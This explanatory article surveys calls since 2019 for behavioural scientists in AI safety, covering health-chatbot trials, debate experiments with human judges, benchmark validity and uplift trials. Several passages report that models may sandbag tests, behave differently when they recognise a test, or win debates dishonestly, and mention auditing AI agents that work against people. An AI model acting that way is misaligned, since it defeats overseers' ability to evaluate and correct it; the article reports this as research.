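# Calls for social and behavioural scientists to help shape AI governance and safety evaluation

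## What the calls ask for and who makes them

Since 2019, researchers inside and outside AI companies have argued that people who study human behaviour should help design AI systems, test their safety and govern them. AI safety research developed mostly within machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. But many of the harms it tries to prevent depend on how people respond to an AI system, such as whether a patient believes a chatbot or whether a would-be attacker can follow its instructions. The researchers making these calls think this part of the problem needs experts in human behaviour.

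Behavioural science is the systematic study of how people think, feel, decide and act, chiefly through psychology, behavioural economics and decision science. *The missing discipline in AI* (Sacher, Michie and colleagues, 2026), an open letter calling for more behavioural science in AI, uses much the same definition. Social science is broader and also includes sociology, anthropology, political science and economics. Some of the people making these calls want experimental psychologists to run trials, and others want ethnographers, who study people by spending long periods among them.

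AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that determine how people build and use AI. Safety evaluation means testing an AI system, before or after release, for its capacity or tendency to cause harm. According to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), an overview of methods for testing text-generating software, testers can measure average performance with a representative sample of ordinary cases, but to assess safety they have to look for the worst case, including what the system does when someone deliberately tries to break it.

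Human research is the collection of data directly from people, by experiment, survey, interview or fieldwork. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey and interview study of researchers in AI safety and ethics, excludes work that only reuses datasets people produced earlier. By that standard, much AI testing that involves people only indirectly isn't human research.

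### Three roles

A chatbot that gives health advice illustrates what the calls ask for. Someone who feels ill types in their symptoms and asks whether to wait, book an appointment or call an ambulance. A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies, writes the answer. A behavioural scientist could supply knowledge for the chatbot's design, evaluate its safety or take part in governing it.

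In design work, she would start with the team's assumptions about its users. Engineers may assume, for instance, that a patient will mention every symptom that matters. Patients often don't know which ones matter, so she might recommend that the chatbot question them, as a doctor would, before it offers an opinion. She would test how different ways of expressing uncertainty change what people do. She would also look at the training, because developers tune many chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and a worried person may well rate a soothing answer above a correct one. In *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team proposes that developers instead reward answers that serve the user's long-term wellbeing, even when this means challenging the user's assumptions.

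As an evaluator, she would test the chatbot with people, usually in a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the chatbot or whatever they normally use, so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the chatbot. The outcome here might be how often people choose the right kind of care. A longer study could follow the same users for months to see whether they begin to put off seeing a doctor. Sacher and colleagues want this sort of follow-up for systems that people use repeatedly, because they expect effects on motivation, confidence and willingness to seek help to build up slowly.

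A role in governance would give social and behavioural scientists a part in decisions about AI. In a company, a social scientist might sit on the committee that decides whether a chatbot is ready for release. In government, she might write the rules under which a public health service buys one. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a brief for the policy institute Data & Society, Oduro and Kneese (2024) proposed that US federal agencies hire social scientists and humanities scholars without also demanding technical qualifications, require vendors to do sociotechnical research, and bring the same expertise into official standards. Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it.

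Evidence for one of these roles isn't necessarily evidence for the others. A scientist can improve a chatbot's wording without having any say over its release. A well-run trial is evidence that trials are worth running, but it doesn't settle whether the person who ran it belongs on a regulator's board. Sacher and colleagues ask for all three roles, so a reader has to check which of them each piece of evidence supports.

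### How developers test for safety now

Developers mostly test the model by itself. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected every safety test they knew of, up to October 2023, for AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of the tests examined what the system can do, but few examined how people interact with it or what it does to society at large. That count is now three years old, and Bo and colleagues note a recent rise in large experiments on emotional reliance and on chatbots that flatter their users, though they still describe randomised trials as rare.

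Much AI safety evaluation relies on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. For a health chatbot, the obvious choice is a set of medical licensing exam questions. Benchmarks are fast, and anyone can rerun them on the next model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) list several weaknesses. Scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise as models become more capable in general, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. A model can also score below its real ability in a test and show its full ability after release. And fixed questions can't capture harm that develops over a long exchange.

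A related problem is that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on the expert review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. This would presumably be a problem for trials with people too, if a model can recognise that it is talking to a paid participant.

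In red-teaming, specialists try to provoke the system into harmful output, such as instructions for an overdose. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercise stops as soon as the harmful text appears, without testing whether a person could have acted on it or found the same information with a search engine. Developers also ask people to judge outputs. When testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example, Google had experts assess whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. The exercise did not measure how much the answers would have helped somebody who wanted a weapon.

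Simulated users seem to offer a way round this. A second large language model (LLM) plays the person, and the tester records how the conversation ends. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared this method and a benchmark with a trial on real people. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and used ten written scenarios in which the reader has fallen ill at home. For each scenario, three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, most of whom used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted.

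| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times higher. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

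Neither licensing questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on licensing questions about the relevant conditions, while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients did better than real people and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

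The participants were reading about an illness rather than experiencing one, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues think newer models are likely to score higher on benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The comparison between methods is more reliable because it used the same models throughout, though ten scenarios per model are few for a correlation and the error margins are wide. These results are a good reason to test with people but a weaker reason to hire behavioural scientists in particular, since the team came from an internet research institute, medicine, biomedical engineering and AI organisations, and no author listed a psychology department.

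### The calls, 2019 to 2026

- February 2019: Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, in OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), asked for experimenters to study the people whose judgements train AI systems, and announced that the company was hiring some.
- July 2023: Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), told readers of the journal *Science* that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers.
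- October 2023: Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed that tests of how people interact with a system, and of its effects on society, should accompany tests of what it can do.
- November 2023: A workshop at Stanford, which Lazar co-organised, brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).
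- May 2024: Oduro and Kneese asked governments to bring social scientists and humanities scholars into hiring, procurement and standards.
- November 2024: Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argued that AI evaluators face the same measurement problems as social scientists, a case they expanded in *Position* (2025).
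- September 2025: The Behavioural Insights Team set out how behavioural science could improve AI systems and also persuade more people to use them.
- January 2026: Vaccaro and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed measuring how far a model increases a person's ability to cause harm.
- March 2026: Sacher and colleagues had published the first version of their open letter by the 27th, when Starling Insights, in *The Missing Discipline in AI* (2026), commented on it, and a revised version followed in June.

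The nine entries, published over seven years, are not all independent, so they are weaker evidence of a growing consensus than their number suggests. Weidinger and colleagues cite Lazar and Nelson, and Oduro and Kneese cite both papers. The focus has also shifted from the people who supply judgements for training (Irving and Askell) to the people who use the finished product (Sacher and colleagues).

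The people and organisations making these calls would benefit if they were answered. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft would get better training data and better tests, and their employers would gain some influence over what counts as a safe product. Academic behavioural scientists would gain funding, posts and standing. Sacher and colleagues ask funders to set aside money for behavioural evaluation. The tools they recommend include the Behaviour Change Wheel, which their co-author Susan Michie introduced with colleagues in 2011. Policy institutes such as Data & Society want governments to rely on the kind of research these institutes do.

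Consultancies have a commercial interest. The Behavioural Insights Team ends its paper by offering to help clients increase adoption of AI, build trust and anticipate risks to society. Those services can conflict. In the same paper, for example, the team advises managers to use social proof and people's aversion to losses to get staff using AI more deeply. Machine-learning researchers have a comparable stake in benchmarks, which they know how to build, so an interest in the outcome doesn't by itself discredit either side.

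Supporters and sceptics disagree on four points. The first is who should have the last word on AI's effects on people, since psychologists, sociologists, ethicists and specialists in human-computer interaction can all claim the subject. The second is whether the findings of behavioural science are reliable enough to guide policy. The third is whether scientists can be independent when the company that sells a system also pays them to study it. The fourth is whether AI safety researchers want the help. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers showed a weaker preference for human research than their sociotechnical colleagues did.

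## Studying the people who train and judge AI systems

Developers largely teach an AI system what people want by asking people. In the earliest of these calls, Irving and Askell argued that nobody knew whether the answers were good enough.

Their argument starts from the difficulty of writing human values down as rules. In a 2018 talk, Askell used the example of the principle that you shouldn't harm someone needlessly. People see immediately that someone who knocks you over while shaking your hand has broken this principle, and that someone who knocks you out of the path of a car hasn't. A programmer would have to spell out what counts as harm, and when it is justified, for every situation the system might meet. So developers instead ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better in particular cases, train a model to predict the answers, and then train the AI system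 to do what the model rates highly.

This works only if people answer well, and Irving and Askell list several reasons why they may not. People judge hastily and favour their own group. They also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, can take expertise in both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too big for anyone to think through. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. When OpenAI announced the paper, it noted that people's ratings of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

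Irving and Askell think a right answer still exists in such cases. Roughly, it is what the person would say with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A training method can try to get closer to it, for instance by asking people for their reasons as well as their preferences. But only experiments can show how a hurried or prejudiced person will respond to the method, because nobody can work that out from its mathematics. They also expected this question to become more pressing, because a more capable system can give answers that are wrong in ways its raters don't notice. If the raters prefer those answers, training will reinforce them, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

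They conclude from this that AI safety needs social scientists, since a background in machine learning doesn't prepare researchers to run careful experiments on people. This last step is the easiest to challenge, because a machine-learning team could learn to run such experiments or read the psychology it needs.

### Debate with a person as judge

The 2019 paper examines in detail a training method called debate, which Irving had proposed the year before with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems receive a question and argue for different answers in short turns. A person reads the exchange and picks as the winner the side that gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so developers can train both systems by having them play each other many times, as they do with systems that play the board game Go.

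Irving and Askell hypothesise that the best strategy in this game is to tell the truth, because a liar faces an opponent who wins by exposing the lie. The judge also has an easier job than someone working alone, because she only has to recognise a flaw in an argument when the other side points it out, rather than find it herself.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. You know what you like, but you don't know enough about the destinations to choose. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which hadn't occurred to you. This would rule out Bali, but the Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska system has no further reply, so Bali wins. You couldn't have reached this answer alone, but you could follow each step and check the facts.

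The exchange provides evidence about the cost and length of the flight, even though neither side mentions them. If the Alaska side is good at predicting which arguments will win, it will have used its strongest objection, so its defeat is evidence that its other objections would also have failed. This reasoning does not hold when the debaters are unskilled, because they may have missed the objection that mattered.

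Debate fails in a worse way when the judge is poor. A judge who accepts any claim that fits her prejudices will reward the systems for making more such claims. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier that improves on the judgement of people above some threshold of ability and worsens the judgement of people below it. They call the threshold an intuition, and they didn't know which side of it most people fall on.

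### Replacing the machines with people

In 2019 AI systems couldn't hold a debate like this in ordinary language, so nobody could test how people would judge one. Irving and Askell proposed having two people debate instead, with one assigned to lie and a third person judging. Researchers could study what makes a judge reliable and apply the lessons once AI systems could replace the human debaters.

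Such an experiment is meant to test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. This is hard to test because the people assigned to lie may be bad at it. The honest side will then win and the method will look safe, even though a trained AI system might lie far better. Researchers also need questions that they can answer and the judge can't, with a plausible wrong answer and some facts that the judge can check. And they have to remove the signs that give human liars away, such as tone of voice, because an AI system wouldn't show them.

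Informal trials at OpenAI showed how easily this can go wrong. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge. They argued by drawing rectangles on the picture and describing what was inside, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by committing the liar to claims about smaller and smaller areas. But a judge could also catch the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that quickly. Irving and Askell were therefore unsure that the result would carry over to machines.

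In another trial, specialists debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who sided with the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. For a second debate, the researchers let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. These were a few games among colleagues, but an experienced experimenter might have caught this sort of problem in advance.

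Irving and Askell modelled the research they wanted on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. Tetlock had found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, and that brief training improved forecasters' accuracy for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

They also asked whether groups judge better than individuals. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result in probability, shows that when judges decide independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.6, this is about 0.65, and with seven judges the probability is about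 0.71. When *p* is 0.4, a majority of three is right only about 35% of the time.

### What the experiments with human judges found

OpenAI carried out part of this plan. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), refers to human studies that OpenAI published in 2020. In those studies, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with tangled arguments whose flaws were hard to find. The researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity. Irving and Askell had hoped for this kind of negative result because it leaves time to change the method.

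Tests elsewhere had mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues showed people debates of one or two turns about hard reading-comprehension questions, and the debates didn't make them more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than a method they called consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on errors in human oversight, explains that in consultancy a single adviser argues for one answer, and the researchers assign the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

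Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden text but used language models as debaters. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by AI, reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, against 60% when they answered unaided. Khan and colleagues also ran tests with language models as judges. As the 2018 proposal predicts, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making a lone adviser more persuasive lowered it.

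The 28-point gain for human judges partly reflects the hidden text, though, because a judge who hasn't read the text can learn a good deal from anyone who has. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

The next experiments studied people who already had an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and ended up with 68 judges. Half of the judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. In each of 896 sessions, a judge decided whether a claim about the disease was true, questioned either two debaters or a single adviser for three rounds, and then decided again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser.

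In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ran five experiments with 507 participants in total. Each participant judged one case about a scientific or technological development that few laypeople know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

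| Experiment and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat the single adviser by ten points, but the adviser is a weak baseline. When it argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer in about half of the sessions. Few people would keep using a real assistant that was wrong half the time. A better baseline is what the judges thought beforehand, and debate improved on that by seven points. Sceptical judges improved with either method, and Rahman and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the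 difference between the two. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with debate than with a single adviser.

The gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is larger, but the final score of 57.6% is less impressive, because judges choosing between two statements would score about 50% by guessing. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the adviser group, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no subject experts check them.

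Carro and colleagues' results for groups are directly relevant to the questions from 2019. Discussing the case after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Independent votes weighted by each judge's confidence did best. The researchers got this last result by regrouping answers they had already collected, so it needs a separate test. Confidence was also a useful signal in itself. Judgements that people made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter of judgements were rated that high.

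In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues published *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 people. They reported that judges' cognitive biases can shift their verdicts on AI debates regardless of which side is right.

These experiments don't settle whether the winning strategy is honest. Rahman's and Carro's teams both instructed ordinary models to argue an assigned position rather than training them to win. Carro's team accepts that its results describe average cases, whereas safety depends on the worst ones. All of the experiments also used questions of fact because, as Irving and Askell explained, researchers have to know the right answer. The original worry was about values, and there is still almost no evidence on those from debates with human judges.

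Developers may also stop using human judges. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges instructed to imitate people of different backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats debate mainly as a way for a weaker judge to score a stronger model's answers during training, and less as an aid to people. Irving and Askell had defended research on people by writing "The algorithms may change; humans will not", but this defence is weaker if training no longer depends on human verdicts.

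Carro and colleagues' results are a reason to keep human judges for now. All five commercial models they tested as judges were right at least 84% of the time before any debate, probably because their training data covered the topics. Reading a debate significantly improved only one of them. If AI judges do well mainly on topics in their training data, their scores are weak evidence of how they would handle questions outside it, where supervision matters most.

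### What became of the 2019 call

OpenAI was recruiting social scientists to work full time on these experiments. Some of its staff had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and still met the participants regularly. The 2020 studies show that the experiments went ahead, but they don't show that social scientists ran them. One later objection is that the call created very few jobs.

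The agenda lasted longer at AISI. Irving was its chief scientist when the UK launched the Alignment Project in 2025, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. The project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in disciplines "from computer sciences to cognitive science".

The project's research agenda has a page on cognitive science, and AISI says the 2019 paper inspired the page's opening list of problems. Several are questions Irving and Askell had asked, which researchers could now apply for funding to answer. The problems include whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident raters or pooled several people's ratings, whether it helps if raters discuss a case first, and whether raters with an AI assistant ignore it or follow it uncritically.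 Carro and colleagues cite this agenda and tested some of its ideas, with funding from other organisations.

AISI also wants to know how well people can audit AI agents that might be working against them. An auditor would search a long stream of harmless activity for a rare dangerous act, and people struggle to stay attentive in such conditions. It's harder to argue here that a machine-learning team could learn what it needs by reading, because the problem is almost entirely one of human attention.

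Cognitive science still plays a supporting role in AISI's plans. AISI explained in 2025 that its alignment team's own agenda centres on mathematical theory, and that the team uses experiments, including those in cognitive science, to check that the theory applies to real models and to fill gaps such as human input. According to AISI, the first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications, and the 60 successful ones include work in economics and cognitive science as well as mathematics and learning theory.

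People inside the institute think the field has been slow. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in shaping the most advanced AI systems. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on AISI's alignment team, had a reason to stress the gap because the proposal was meant to recruit colleagues. Still, the verdict is discouraging seven years after the original call, and it comes from people well placed to know. *AI alignment is a human problem*, another 2026 paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, names five weak points in human supervision, adding limited attention and conflicting values to the biases and lack of expertise that the 2019 paper had described.

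### Using psychology to design the model itself

In 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team proposed using knowledge of human thinking to build AI systems as well as to train them. It likens language models to System 1, the fast, intuitive mode of thought in a well-known psychological theory, and notes that people can also switch to System 2, which is slower and more deliberate. It recommends giving AI systems a "metacognitive controller", a component that would choose how to tackle each problem.

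The principle behind the controller is resource rationality. Thinking takes time and effort, so a good reasoner continues only while the likely gain in accuracy justifies them. By this standard, the team argues, current models think too long about simple problems and stop too soon on complex ones. Developers could train a model to make better choices by rewarding useful habits of thought, such as looking at a problem from someone else's perspective.

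It also proposes that software analyse the user's language as they type, so that the chatbot can reassure someone who is stressed or offer to list the risks when someone seems to be considering only the benefits. Users could also learn to ask the chatbot to act as a sceptical reviewer. The Behavioural Insights Team acknowledges that having AI influence people in this way carries a serious risk, because somebody has to decide what the influence is for.

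The Behavioural Insights Team sells advice of this kind, and its evidence that developers need it could also support the opposite conclusion. The team says dozens of studies in advanced AI already draw on the theory of two modes of thought, which suggests that engineers can borrow from psychology without hiring psychologists. The team would answer that engineers have borrowed a simplified version and missed the part about choosing between the modes. Researchers could test this by building a controller that uses the missing part and seeing whether it beats one that engineers develop by trial and error.

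### Whether the results needed social scientists

Like the trial of health chatbots, the debate experiments are a strong argument for testing with people. Nobody could have deduced from the rules that discussion would add nothing to a debate, or that a single adviser would talk half the judges out of a correct answer. The 2020 studies at OpenAI found ways to cheat that could be discovered only by watching people play.

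The experiments also drew on social science. Carro and colleagues took their group methods from research on the wisdom of crowds, including a small-group discussion format that Navajas and colleagues published in 2018, and these methods produced their best result. But most of the team list computing or AI institutions. The affiliations include two neuroscience laboratories and no psychology department. In this case, people from other fields were able to make good use of social science findings.

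These teams may have lacked judgement about study design. An adviser assigned to be wrong half the time is a poor baseline, and groups that start ten points apart are difficult to compare. Experimental psychologists spend much of their training on such problems, though having one on the team wouldn't have guaranteed a better study. They would probably be most useful for testing how well people judge debates about values, the part of the 2019 programme that nobody has yet managed. Because there is no answer key, researchers would first have to define good judgement and show that their test measures it, which is the problem of construct validity.

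## Measuring AI risk with social-science methods

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, trust or good judgement. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea to check tests of personality. Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, think people who evaluate AI systems need it too, because bias, safety and reasoning ability are abstract and people disagree about what they mean. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring such concepts, including ideology and democracy.

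Critics complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from a vague idea straight to a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in broad terms, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation counts as one. If they decided differently, the score mixes several definitions and nobody can tell which.

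### From a vague idea to a score

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. The levels are the broad concept, a precise definition, the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements. The paper's worked example is text that demeans social groups. The same steps apply to emotional dependence on a chatbot, which most people would recognise but define differently.

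The broad concept of dependence on chatbots includes everything people might mean by the term. One person thinks of a man who talks to a chatbot every night because he is lonely, and another of a teenager who can't make a decision without one. Some would object to the word "dependence" because a housebound user may see the chatbot as a lifeline.

The second step is to choose a definition and connect it to things that researchers can observe. For example, a team might define emotional dependence on a chatbot as the extent to which users turn to it for comfort before they turn to people, and feel distress when they can't use it. Two possible indicators are how many times a user went to the chatbot first out of the last ten times they felt upset, and how distressed they felt, from 0 to 10, during a day without it.

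The team also has to decide how to combine the two scores. Adding them would rate a user who scores ten on one and zero on the other as moderately dependent, while multiplying them would rate the same user as not dependent at all. The team can't settle this with statistics, because the disagreement is about what dependence is.

The team builds an instrument only after that, perhaps a daily diary on the user's phone or software that searches chat logs for requests for comfort. The diary relies on people admitting to something embarrassing. People are more candid in their chats, but the logs don't show when a user decided not to call a friend.

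Next the team chooses whom to measure. A random sample of all users might include very few who are heavily dependent, so the average could look reassuring even if a small group had serious problems. Sampling heavy users would provide more information about that group but wouldn't show how common the problem is.

Finally, the researchers check whether the score means what they think it does. They have no known correct score to compare it with, so Wallach and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of evidence.

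| Kind of validity | What to ask about a dependence score |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look reasonable to users, clinicians and colleagues? |
| Content | Does the definition include the main features of dependence, and does the diary match the definition? |
| Convergent | Do high scorers also score high on an established measure of something similar? |
| Discriminant | Does the score differ from measures of other things, such as loneliness or hours of use? |
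| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what researchers already know about dependence? |
| Predictive | Do high scorers react worse when the service goes down? |
| Consequential | What happens when somebody acts on the score? |

The discriminant check shows why hours of use would be a poor substitute for this work, though an easy one. A translator may spend all day with a chatbot without feeling anything about it. The last check concerns harm that the measurement itself can cause. If a company cut off everyone with a high score, some users would lose a source of comfort and the rest would learn to give false answers in their diaries.

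Separating the definition from the instrument also lets more people take part. A user or a clinician can object to a definition of dependence without being able to read the code that measures it. In the example of demeaning text, disabled people might point out that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational".

Wallach and colleagues say that evaluators who lack the time, budget or desire to talk to social scientists don't have to, though it is probably a good idea if the stakes are high. These conversations help most when a team is defining the concept it wants to measure and when it is checking validity. This position is more modest than the claim in their title that evaluation is "a social science measurement challenge". On their account, evaluators need the social-science method but can use much of it without a social scientist's help.

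### What 445 benchmarks measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark designers do this work. Bean also led the trial of health chatbots. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper.

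Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, meaning other researchers define the concept differently or no clear definition exists. Benchmarks for alignment, or whether a system does what people intend, often measured contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

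Many designers also took questions from wherever they could find them, such as maths exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers. This makes the exams a poor sample of mathematical reasoning.

Bean and colleagues concluded that nearly every paper they reviewed had a weakness in at least one area. The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because when two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, which may matter more for safety. The reviewers were experts in machine learning and language processing who applied an idea from psychology to their own field.

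Researchers can also test validity quantitatively. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from a latent factor model. In its simplest form, a language model's score on benchmark *j* is λⱼ*f* + *e*ⱼ, where *f* is the underlying ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and *e*ⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If several maths benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on unrelated tests. Wallach and colleagues mention a case that fails this sort of check, in which scores for mathematical reasoning rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.

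Better benchmarks would still miss effects that only appear when people use a system, such as emotional dependence or how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. In the three-layer scheme that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023, benchmarks belong almost entirely to the first layer, which covers what a system can do by itself.

### Measuring what people can do with a model

A human uplift study, usually a randomised controlled trial (RCT), measures how much an AI system improves what people can do compared with the tools they already have. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to run such studies routinely for dangerous capabilities, with at least three conditions: people using a search engine and other ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the system's help. Without the AI-only condition, researchers can't tell whether people and the system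 achieved something together or people simply copied the system's answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio, *U*, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If 5% of people succeed alone and 10% succeed with a model, *U* is 2. If nobody succeeds alone but some people do with the model, *U* is infinite, and they would treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they didn't have. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how many people succeed without AI, so a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 also gives a *U* of 2.

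Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need a safe, similar task as a substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on several dimensions, calculating how similar they are, and checking that performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They would accept a substitute that explained more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. That threshold could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers still couldn't test the substitute against the dangerous task itself.

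Most of the earlier trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants, an Anthropic laboratory study with eight and a pilot laboratory trial with ten. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit. Anthropic found no evidence of one, but a study with eight people could have detected only a very large effect.

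### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The models now do very well on written tests of biology, and governments worry that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

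The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

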